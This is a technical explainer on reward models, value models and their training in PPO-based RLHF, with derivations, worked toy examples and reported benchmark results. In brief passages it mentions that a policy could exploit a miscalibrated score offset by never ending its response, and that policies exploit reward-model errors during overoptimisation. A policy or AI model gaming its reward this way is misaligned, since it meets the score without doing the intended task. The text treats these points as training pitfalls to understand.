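# Reward Models and Value Functions in PPO-Based RLHF

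## The models and quantities in PPO-based RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits tasks whose goal is hard to write down but whose results people can easily compare, such as summarizing a post or answering a question helpfully. In the classic version, developers fit a network, called the reward model, to human comparisons of finished responses. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The best-known algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

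PPO normally also uses a value model, a second network that maps text to a single number. Given a partly written response, it estimates how much reward the language model will receive from that point on. The reward model and the value model can look nearly identical in code, so they are easy to confuse.

### Three stages of training

The InstructGPT models are the usual reference point. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built them from OpenAI's GPT-3 and described them in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate good responses that contractors had written.

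The second stage produced the reward model. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The developers took the fine-tuned model, removed the final layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities over tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and had it output a single number instead. They trained this network with the Bradley–Terry loss, which fits the difference between two responses' scores to the probability that people prefer one to the other.

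PPO comes third, and here the language model takes the name "policy". This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. It repeats a loop:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. A frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference model, supplies its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the training code charges the policy for drifting away from them.
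3. The value model estimates the remaining reward at every token. The code combines these estimates with the rewards to get an advantage for each token, meaning how much better that token was than the policy's average choice at that point.
4. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. A separate loss moves the value model closer to the returns that the policy earned.

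The loop then repeats with new responses from the updated policy. For example, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024), an open reproduction of earlier OpenAI work on summarization, used a million responses in total, in batches of 512, with four passes over each batch.

### The four networks

| Network | What it reads | What it outputs | During PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
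| Policy | The prompt and the tokens so far | A probability for each possible next token | Updated |
| Reference model | The same | The same, from the starting weights | Frozen |
| Reward model | The prompt and a finished response | One score, at the end token | Frozen |
| Value model | The prompt and the tokens so far | One estimate of the reward still to come | Updated |

The end token is the special token that closes a response. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains the split in the last column. A fixed reward model gives the policy a stationary target. The value model has to keep training because it estimates the reward the current policy will receive, which changes whenever the policy does. Frozen networks also use less compute and memory because they only run forward passes, while the value model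 needs its own gradients and optimizer memory, much as the policy does.

The reward model is frozen only during a single PPO run. Between runs, developers can collect comparisons of the newer policy's responses and fit a new reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, although most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

### History and present use

The RLHF method started outside language modeling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. They fitted a reward function to people's choices between the clips and trained the agents on it, updating the reward function as the agents learned. They trained the agents with A2C (advantage actor-critic) and TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, rather than with PPO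 itself.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using PPO and a penalty for drifting from the original model. In their summarization runs, they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning. This setup was hard to debug, and label quality was hard to maintain. They recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains, as in the table above.

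In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, collecting human feedback in batches. They also used separate networks for the value function and the policy so that early value-function updates would not damage the pretrained policy. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general instructions, and labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

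PPO with a learned reward model is less central in 2026 than it once was. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer to a math problem or runs tests on code, so there may be no learned reward model. The value model has also become optional. GRPO and RLOO, two alternatives to PPO, sample several responses to the same prompt and score each one relative to the others, which avoids the memory and effort needed to train a value model.

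Besta and colleagues report that recent reasoning systems often use GRPO, though some, such as VAPO, still use PPO, and that open-source libraries such as OpenRLHF support both. They name no production system of 2026 that pairs PPO with a learned reward model. This is weak evidence that none exists, because large companies often don't disclose their methods, as Lambert notes. Open libraries still support the pairing and researchers still use it, but it is unclear how much the leading commercial models still depend on it.

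### A two-token example

A toy problem makes the definitions easier to hold on to. Suppose that every response to some prompt has two tokens and then an end token. The first token is A or B, and the second is C or D. The frozen reward model gives these scores:

| Response | AC | AD | BC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This example compares two snapshots of the policy, one early and one later. Both pick A half the time. After A, the early policy picks C 25% of the time, and the later policy picks C 90% of the time. After B, the two policies choose between C and D in the same proportions. The early policy is also the reference model because PPO started from it.

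### Prefixes, rewards and returns

Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response, where yₙ is the end token. The prefix at step t is the prompt plus everything written before that step:

sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Reinforcement learning textbooks call this the state, and they call the next token yₜ the action. In the toy problem the first prefix is the bare prompt. If the policy writes A, the next prefix is the prompt followed by A. Nothing else happens between the two, because the new prefix is always just the old one with a token added. (In a robotics problem the same action can lead to different states.)

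Some authors instead treat the whole response as one action. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", meaning a problem with a single decision and a single payoff, even though they apply the drift penalty to each token. The token-by-token description is the useful one for the value model, because treating the response as one action leaves no half-written responses to evaluate.

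The policy π gives the next token the probability π(yₜ | sₜ), and the reference model gives it π_ref(yₜ | sₜ). The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, compares them. At every token before the last, the reward consists of this penalty alone:

Rₜ = −β log [π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)]

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Huang and colleagues used 0.05. The penalty for a single token can be a small bonus when the policy gave that token less probability than the reference model did, but the average penalty over the policy's own token distribution is never negative.

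At the end token the reward model's score r(x, y) joins in:

Rₙ = r(x, y) − β log [π(yₙ | sₙ) / π_ref(yₙ | sₙ)]

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of the token log probabilities. The total reward for the response is therefore r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which is how Stiennon et al. and Ziegler et al. write it. Spreading the penalty over the tokens does not change this total.

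The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from there to the end:

Gₜ = Rₜ + Rₜ₊₁ + … + Rₙ

Many reinforcement learning problems discount later rewards. RLHF for language models normally does not, because what matters is the response as a whole.

### Values and advantages

The value of a prefix is the expected return if a given policy writes the rest:

V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, with π choosing the remaining tokens]

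The superscript matters because the value of the prefix A depends on what the policy tends to write next, which differs between the early and later policies. The reward model's score for AC, by contrast, is 2 whichever policy wrote it. Strictly, the value function is the mathematical quantity and the value model is the network that estimates it, but papers often use "value function" for both.

The advantage of a token is the expected return after choosing it, minus the value of the prefix where the policy made the choice. Since the token fixes the next prefix, Lambert points out, the definition reduces to:

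Adv(sₜ, yₜ) = Rₜ + V^π(sₜ₊₁) − V^π(sₜ)

The value after the end token is zero because no rewards remain. The advantage at a prefix also averages to zero over the policy's choices, because it measures how much better or worse each token is than the policy's average there. The true values are unknown, so PPO uses the value model's estimates, usually through generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which combines them with the observed rewards.

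### Where the advantage enters PPO

PPO reuses each batch for several updates, so the policy soon differs a little from the version that wrote the responses. The algorithm tracks the change with a ratio, the token's probability now divided by its probability at the time of writing:

ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ)

Schulman and colleagues write this ratio as r with a subscript t and use the same symbol for the reward, which is worth knowing before reading the paper. For each token, PPO maximizes the average of:

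min( ρₜ · Advₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Advₜ )

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. PPO makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, but with ε at 0.2 the incentive disappears once the token's probability has moved 20% from its old value in that direction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

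The reward model's score and the value model's estimate enter this formula only through Advₜ. The score is part of the reward, and the estimate is part of what the code compares that reward with. The value model is trained on a separate loss, the squared difference between its estimate and a target computed from the returns.

### Why people confuse the two scoring networks

In code, the reward model and the value model are both transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with a small linear layer on top that outputs one number. Besta and colleagues, in their cost analysis, describe the main difference as where this layer is applied: at the last token in the reward model and at every token in the value model. This difference is partly a convention, because the reward model's layer can be applied at any token without causing an error, although training only gave meaning to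 its output at the last one.

Researchers often initialize the value model from the reward model, as Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. did, so the two can start PPO with the same weights.

The vocabulary also makes the two models easy to confuse. "Score" can describe the output of either one. "Critic" is the standard name for the value model, but in ordinary English a critic judges finished work, which is what the reward model does. Stiennon and colleagues write that the reward model's last layer "outputs a scalar value", where "value" just means a number. In the PPO stage described by Ouyang and colleagues, the reward model supplied the value function's starting weights. They avoided 175-billion-parameter reward models partly because these were "less suitable to be used as the value function during RL", which, read alone, sounds as if one network did both jobs.

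Huang and colleagues come closest to equating the reward model (RM) with the value model, which they describe as "effectively acting as a per-token RM". In the same sentence, they say that the value model predicts, at each token, the return at the end of the episode. That prediction depends on how the current policy will finish the response, and the human comparisons used to train the reward model contain no information about that policy's future choices.

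## What human comparisons teach the reward model

Each training example for the reward model consists of a prompt, two complete responses and a record of which one a person preferred. The data contain no scores for individual responses, so developers infer them from these choices using a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response i a positive strength pᵢ. When people compare i with j, the model assumes that they choose i with probability

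P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A response three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four. A network can output negative numbers, though, and a strength can't be negative. The standard fix, which Lambert works through step by step, is to treat the network's output as the logarithm of the strength, so that pᵢ = exp(rᵢ). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) gives

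P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the toy problem, AC scores 2 and AD scores 0, so the model predicts that people prefer AC to AD with probability σ(2) ≈ 88%. BC scores 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer AC to BC is σ(1) ≈ 73%. BC and BD have equal scores, so the model predicts that people prefer each one 50% of the time.

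Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This ties the predictions together: if AC beats BC 73% of the time and BC beats AD 73% of the time, then 88% for AC over AD follows automatically. Real people can violate this. If most of them preferred AC to BC, BC to AD and AD to AC, no set of scores would fit. Lambert describes the model as a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair. (Whether the fitted scores deserve to be called "reward" is a separate dispute.)

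### The loss and its gradient

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Some papers write the loss as log(1 + exp(r(x, y_r) − r(x, y_c))), which is the same quantity. The loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13, if a person prefers AC to AD, and 2.13 if the person prefers AD.

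Write Δ for the chosen score minus the rejected score. The gradient with respect to the network's weights is

∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · [∇r(x, y_c) − ∇r(x, y_r)]

A training step moves against this gradient, pushing the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down. The strength of the push, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred. A label that favors AC over AD pushes with a strength of only 0.12, while a label that favors AD pushes the other way with a strength of 0.88.

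Suppose 88 out of 100 people choose AC. When the reward model predicts that same share, the 88 people's pushes to widen the gap between the scores total 88 × 0.12, and the other 12 people's pushes to narrow it total 12 × 0.88. These totals cancel, so training settles where the predicted share matches the real one. If all 100 people choose AC, no choices push the other way, and the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues, though ever more slowly.

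According to Lambert, most developers make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. That may be too cautious. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from a range of base models and datasets, and eight of the eighteen best were trained on their data twice.

A labeler who ranks nine responses to the same prompt, as some InstructGPT labelers did, produces 36 pairs. Lambert explains that these pairs are highly correlated and that scattering them through the dataset made the reward model overfit. InstructGPT's developers instead kept all the pairs for a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses.

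### A scale with no natural zero

Adding 5 to every score in the toy problem gives AC a score of 7, AD a score of 5, and BC and BD scores of 6. AC still leads AD by 2 points, and the prediction is still 88%. The loss on every possible comparison is unchanged, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish the new scores from the old ones. Because people only compare responses to the same prompt, the added number can also differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. A score of 7 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore not evidence that the first response is better.

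The comparisons do determine the spacing between scores. Doubling all four scores would raise the predicted probability that AC is preferred to AD from 88% to 98%, which would not match the labels.

Huang and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter reward models from four random seeds. The models' accuracy hardly varied (standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points), but their average score on the validation data varied a lot (standard deviation of 2.4 around a mean of 0.9). This is what one would expect when the loss constrains the differences between scores but not their overall level.

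Developers therefore choose a zero after training. Huang and colleagues, following OpenAI's earlier work on summarization, ran the reward model over the human-written reference summaries, averaged the scores, and shifted the output layer's bias to make that average 0. After this shift, a positive score means that the reward model scores a summary above the average for the reference summaries. Because the same shift applies to the whole dataset, it can't remove offsets that differ between prompts.

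The absolute level of the scores doesn't affect which of two responses ranks higher, but it does matter to the value model, which has to predict the actual level of the return. It also matters wherever the code combines scores with hand-picked constants. In the set-up that Huang and colleagues describe, a response that never produces an end token gets a fixed score of −1. That works as a penalty if ordinary responses score around 0. If they scored around −6, a policy could get a higher score by never producing an end token.

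### One trained output per response

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the number that the reward model outputs at the end token, so it doesn't directly train the numbers the model outputs at earlier tokens. Training still affects how the network processes those tokens, because its internal state at the end token draws on all of them. This lets the model score the response as a whole.

Huang and colleagues printed the reward model's outputs at individual tokens of a summary written by one of their PPO-trained models. The output is −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 at the fifth, −1.83 two tokens before the end, and 0.65 at the end token, which is the only output used as the score. They saw the same pattern with every policy and reward model they examined, and the earlier outputs were "almost always negative".

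Nothing in the training supports reading such a sequence as a summary that began badly and recovered. Even the minus signs are uninformative, because the normalization sets the zero using end-token outputs and does not control the values at other positions.

The earlier outputs might still carry some information about quality, whatever their level. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested this on reward models trained with the standard loss, built from seven open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. At the end token, the models picked the preferred response in 83.9% to 93.5% of held-out pairs. Halfway through the responses, they picked it in 48.0% to 60.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Only the two largest models reached 60%, so the untrained outputs do carry a little information.

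Half a response can be enough to judge by. With extra loss terms that train the intermediate outputs, the largest model reached 88.9% at the same halfway point. Without that training, the intermediate outputs are also erratic. In the reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, they typically jumped by about 3 points between neighboring tokens, more than the gap between AC and AD.

### A judgment of finished text

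The reward model therefore estimates only how labelers would judge a finished response against other finished responses to the same prompt. The dataset that Huang and colleagues used records which policy wrote each summary, but the reward model's input is only the post and the summary, so the policy's identity can't affect the score.

The target also does not depend on what the current policy would write next, because both responses in a comparison are already complete. In the toy problem, people's choices among AC, AD, BC and BD do not indicate how often a policy follows A with C, and the reward model's output at A could be −4 or 9 without changing the loss.

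### How accurate reward models are

Developers usually measure accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score. A model often can't reach 100% because people disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't reflect how far apart the two scores are, so Huang and colleagues plotted it against the score difference. A well-calibrated model would be right 88% of the time at a difference of 2. Accuracy rose with the difference but didn't closely follow the curve expected of a well-calibrated model.

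Huang and colleagues' reward models for Reddit posts picked the summary labelers preferred 62.8% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. Errors were more common on close calls. On the labelers' 1-to-9 confidence scale, the largest model's accuracy was 79.5% at 1, fell to 58.1% at 6 and rose again to 76.5% at 9. The researchers were puzzled that it did so well on pairs with "very low" confidence. A simpler reading is that 1 and 9 both mark strong preferences, but for opposite summaries.

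Those figures are now out of date. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss and focused on improving the data, ending up with 26 million pairs. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 96.4% on RewardBench, a standard collection of pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. On a harder test of real human preferences from the PPE benchmark, it scored 77.3%, compared with 62.2% for their previous model of the same size. An experimental version, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels swapped, scored 97.8% and 79.8% on the two tests.

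More data didn't help by itself. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model. In a controlled comparison of filtering methods, human checking raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while checking by language models alone raised it by 0.1. But people checked only a small part of the final dataset. Most of it was sorted by earlier reward models and by language models guided by similar human-labeled examples, so "human comparisons" now only loosely describes what reward models train on.

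For most prompts in RewardBench 2, a benchmark from Malik and colleagues, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, partly because the good response is compared with more bad ones. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model got 84.1% overall, with 98.4% on recognizing on-topic answers and 66.3% on checking whether answers follow precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u."

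| Reward model | Test | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization models, 1B to 6.9B (2024) | Reddit summaries | 50% | 63% to 69% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (2025) | RewardBench | 50% | 96.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (2025) | PPE human preferences | 50% | 77.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (2025) | RewardBench 2 | 25% | 84.1% |
| Standard model on Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | Held-out pairs from its own dataset | 50% | 92.6% |
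| Standard model on Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | Helpful-Harmless | 50% | 61.9% |

The last two rows come from Nikulkov and describe the same model. It trained on an 80,000-pair Skywork dataset, and its accuracy fell by 31 points on Helpful-Harmless, an older set of preferences about assistant behavior. Part of the drop is due to the test itself, since even a model trained on Helpful-Harmless got only 72.2% there. The rest is due to the change of data, so an accuracy figure means little without the name of the test set.

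### Why some pipelines collect new comparisons

The texts also change during PPO, because the policy gradually stops writing like the models whose responses people compared. In the toy problem, the early policy writes AC 12.5% of the time and the later policy writes it 45% of the time. If people compared only the early policy's responses, relatively few labels bear on AC, the response that now matters most.

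Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that more comparisons of the starting policy's responses can't give the reward model the best possible fit to the current policy's responses. They assume that a network of limited size can't represent human preferences exactly, which is surely true in practice, so training has to accept larger errors on some responses to reduce errors on others. Even with unlimited comparisons, training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the starting policy's responses, and some other set of weights will generally do better on the current policy's. The quality of the fit therefore changes as the policy does, even though people's judgment of any given text stays the same.

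It is harder to say how much this lowers accuracy. Huang and colleagues used data with 47 different pairings of policies in the training set and 241 in the validation set. Their 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy ranged from 50.8% on one batch of labels to 77.1% on another, though the batches may also differ in other ways. However, their largest model was 68.6% accurate on summaries of news articles, which were absent from its training data, and its accuracy on Reddit posts was almost the same.

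General benchmarks won't reveal the problem, because their responses come from other models. Malik and colleagues ran PPO from the same starting policy with 17 different reward models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts, even when its benchmark score was high.

The direct remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses, but this is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the old comparisons instead. They multiply each pair's loss by the probability that the current policy writes those two responses, divided by the probability that the starting policy does. In the toy problem, a comparison of AC with BC would count 3.6 times as much for the later policy, and a comparison of AC with AD about half as much.

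These ratios become extreme for long responses, so the method flattens them by raising them to the power of 0.001. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, with a larger reward model used in place of human judges. But the method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent copy of the policy. In a single-seed test, that change alone produced about two-thirds of the gain, so the evidence that the reweighting itself helps is modest.

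Repeated rounds of fresh comparisons have better support, at least in simulation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated retraining with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. With each round, the retrained reward models came closer to the gold standard, and policies exploited their errors less. The improvement began to level off after three rounds.

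## What returns teach the value function

The value model trains on prefixes of responses generated by the current policy, each paired with the return that followed, rather than on comparisons between responses. Each return is one sample of what can follow a prefix, while the value V^π(s) is the average return over everything the policy might generate next. Training with a squared-error loss moves the model's predictions toward that average, because the mean minimizes expected squared error.

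### From sampled returns to an average

Fix a prefix s and let v be the value model's output there. If the policy continued from s many times and earned returns G, the average squared error would be

E[(v − G)²] = (v − E[G])² + Var(G)

This follows from writing v − G as (v − E[G]) − (G − E[G]), squaring it and taking the average. The cross term vanishes because G − E[G] averages to zero. Of the two remaining terms, only (v − E[G])² depends on v, and it is smallest when v equals E[G], which is V^π(s).

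In the toy problem, the early policy's return after A is 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. An output of 0.5, the mean return, has an average squared error of 0.75, while outputs of 0 and 1 both have an error of 1. The 0.75 is the variance of the return, which no value model can remove because at A the policy hasn't yet chosen between C and D. If the loss were absolute error instead, the best output would be the median return, which is 0.

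Returns are often all-or-nothing, especially when a program checks a math answer. Squared error trains the value model to predict their average. *Start Classifying* (2026) points out that when returns are 0 or 1, this average is the probability of success, which is the value PPO needs. Its experiments kept that target and changed only the loss, from squared error to a classification loss. The value model predicted a distribution over 101 possible values and passed the mean to PPO. A 7-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on five sets of math problems rose from 15.9% to 18.7%.

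### No human label reaches the value model

Human labels train the reward model but not the value model. The value model fits returns made up of the reward model's scores for the policy's new responses, minus any KL penalties. A person's preference for AC over AD helps set the 2-point gap between the two responses' scores, but the value model only receives examples such as "prompt plus A, return 2".

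If people's preferences changed overnight, the value model's training data would stay the same until somebody retrained the reward model. If the reward model overrates AC, the value model learns the overrated score. (Its starting weights may come from the reward model, but its loss contains no comparisons.)

The value loss also doesn't depend on where the score came from, so the value model trains the same way when a program supplies the score, as with verifiable rewards. Most recent experiments on value models, including nearly all of those below, use verifiable rewards, so their results come from math problems, games and tool use rather than human preferences.

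### One reward model, two sets of values

We ignore KL penalties for now. After A, the early policy scores 2 with probability 25% and 0 otherwise, so the value of A is 0.5. The later policy scores 2 with probability 90%, so the value of A is 1.8. After B, the score is always 1. Both policies pick A half the time, so the value of the bare prompt is the average of the values of A and B, which is 0.75 for the early policy and 1.4 for the later one.

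| Quantity | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value of prefix A | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Value of prefix B | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the bare prompt | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| Advantage of A | −0.25 | +0.4 |
| Advantage of B | +0.25 | −0.4 |

PPO would make A less likely under the early policy and more likely under the later one. The ranking of A and B flips even though the reward model's four scores stay the same. Both rankings are correct, because A is a poor start for a policy that usually goes on to write D and a good start for one that usually goes on to write C.

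The two policies' values agree once no choices remain. At the prefix AC, only the end token is left, so the value under either policy is 2, which is also the reward model's score.

### KL penalties and the zero point

The early policy is also the reference model, so it pays no KL penalty and its values stay as they are. The later policy does pay. With β at 0.1, writing C after A costs 0.1 × log(0.9 / 0.25), or 0.128. Writing D earns a bonus of 0.201. The return after A is therefore 1.872 with probability 90% and 0.201 with probability 10%:

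V(A) = 0.9 × 1.872 + 0.1 × 0.201 ≈ 1.70

This number doesn't appear in the human comparisons, because the drop from 1.8 depends on β and two models' token probabilities, none of which labelers see. If β were 0.05, as in Huang and colleagues' work, the value would be 1.75, even with the same labels and scores.

Developers can also keep the penalty out of the return. Lambert notes that GRPO code usually puts it directly in the policy's loss and that many reasoning runs have dropped it. Without the penalty in the return, the value is just the expected score, though it still depends on the policy.

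The value model also has to learn the zero point of the scores. Adding 5 to all four scores doesn't change the reward model's loss, but it adds 5 to every return. The early policy's values become 5.75 at the prompt, 5.5 at A and 6 at B. The advantage of A is still −0.25 because the added fives cancel. A value model that had fitted the old returns perfectly would now be 5 too low at every prefix, and its average squared error would initially be 25 higher. Because the reward model is trained on comparisons, its scores can also have a different offset for each prompt, and the value model has to learn all of these offsets.

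### One update with GAE

PPO's training code usually computes both the advantages and the value model's targets with GAE, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analyzed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Write V̂ for the value model's estimate. GAE starts from the change in the estimate at each token, plus any reward at that token:

δₜ = Rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

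The estimate after the end token counts as zero. The advantage adds up these terms from token t onward, with less weight on later ones:

Advₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

(The original formula also contains a discount factor, which is 1 here.)

Suppose the policy writes AC, the value model outputs 0.9 at the prompt and 0.6 at A, λ is 0.95, and there are no KL penalties. The end token always follows C, so we treat C and the end token as one step, which receives the score of 2.

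1. At the first token, δ₁ = 0 + 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. The estimate fell when the policy wrote A.
2. At the second token, δ₂ = 2 + 0 − 0.6 = 1.4. The score was much higher than the estimate at A.
3. The advantage of C is 1.4. The advantage of A is −0.3 + 0.95 × 1.4 = 1.03.
4. Each regression target is the old estimate plus the advantage: 0.9 + 1.03 = 1.93 at the prompt and 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0 at A.

This sample raises the probability of A, although A's true advantage under the early policy is −0.25. That policy writes D after A three times as often as C, and the same calculation for AD gives A an estimated advantage of −0.87. Over many samples, A's estimated advantage averages about −0.4, so the net effect is to lower A's probability. The targets at A are 2 for AC and 0 for AD, and they average 0.5, the true value.

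The code must compute the advantages from estimates made before the value model's update. If the value model first trained on this sample until it output 2 at both prefixes, both δ terms would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the response. Schulman and colleagues therefore updated the policy first. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, updates the value model first but computes the advantages from estimates saved before that update.

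### Returns or bootstrapping

The parameter λ sets how far the calculation relies on the value model's own later estimates, which is called bootstrapping. For the same sample, three settings give:

| λ | Advantage of A | Advantage of C | Target at the prompt | Target at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.93 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With λ at 0, the target at the prompt is the value model's estimate at A. The score directly affects only the last prefix's target, so the good result from AC reaches earlier prefixes one at a time, with each round of updates. With λ at 1, each target is the observed return, and the value model's estimate is used in the advantage only as a baseline. Settings in between give a weighted average of the two. At 0.95, the bootstrapped advantage of −0.3 gets a weight of 0.05 and the full-return advantage of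 1.1 gets 0.95, which again makes 1.03.

Full returns are noisy because they depend on the random sampling of every later token. Bootstrapped estimates vary less, but an inaccurate value model can bias them. On a simulated pole-balancing task, Schulman and colleagues saw the fastest learning with λ between 0.92 and 0.98. When they taught a simulated robot to stand up, λ values of 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well.

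These settings were for the advantage. Schulman and colleagues used full returns as the value function's targets, and they noticed no difference when they tried bootstrapped targets. So the advantage and the value targets don't need the same λ, even though common code computes both at once.

Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models. Whether this is sensible depends on the length of the response. At the first token of a 53-token summary, the longest that Huang and colleagues allowed, the final δ term has a weight of 0.95⁵², or about 7%. At the first token of a 1,000-token answer, the weight is practically zero, so the score affects early tokens only through the value model's estimates. This is a good reason to prefer λ = 1 for long answers, and *T1* uses that setting.

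With λ at 1, no KL penalty and a single score at the end, every prefix in a response gets the same target. For the response AC, the target is 2 at both the prompt and A, and for AD it is 0 at both. The values of the prompt and A still differ, because the prompt's value also averages in returns from responses that begin with B. In a long response, however, most prefixes occur only once, so the value model can't average over repeats and has to generalize from similar prefixes.

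In practice, value models are bad at tracking how expected return changes within a response. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems and estimated the true value of many prefixes by letting the policy finish each one several times. Those values often changed sharply from one reasoning step to the next, while the value model's estimates barely moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

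Part of the explanation is an identity. For T prefixes with estimates vₜ, average estimate v̄ and a shared target G,

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − G)² = (v̄ − G)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalizes differences between estimates in the same response. As derived earlier, the loss is still smallest at the true values, however much these vary, if there is enough data and the network is flexible enough. The penalty must therefore matter because real training doesn't fully meet these conditions. Li and colleagues also found that neighboring prefixes, which differ by one token, produce nearly identical gradients, so training on all of them adds less information than it seems to.

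Applying the value loss at only three well-separated prefixes per response reduced the error by 36% at prefixes 30% of the way through a response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. The target was unchanged, so much of the flatness came from how the value model was trained.

### Value clipping

Many PPO implementations also limit how far the value model's estimate can move on one batch. They compute the squared error twice, once with the new estimate and once with a copy that they clip to within ε of the old estimate, and they use the larger error:

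max( (V̂ − target)², (clip(V̂, V̂_old − ε, V̂_old + ε) − target)² )

In the example, the old estimate at the prompt is 0.9 and the target is 1.93. Let ε be 0.2, and suppose a few gradient steps have raised the estimate to 1.2. The ordinary squared error is 0.53. The clipped estimate is 1.1, with a squared error of 0.69, so the code uses the larger error, 0.69. A slight change in the estimate doesn't change this error, so the gradient is zero and this sample stops raising the estimate. If the estimate had moved away from the target instead, the ordinary error would be larger, and its gradient would move the estimate back toward the target.

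Huang and colleagues and *T1* both set ε to 0.2, but the settings aren't equally strict. Policy clipping limits a ratio of probabilities, which has no units, while value clipping limits the change in a predicted value, which is in units of reward. If returns run from 0 to 1, then 0.2 is a fifth of the range. The scores from Huang and colleagues' largest reward model had a standard deviation of 1.9 on the validation data, so 0.2 is a tight limit there. If all scores rose by 5, a value model whose predictions moved by 0.2 per batch would need 25 batches to catch up.

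### A target that moves with the policy

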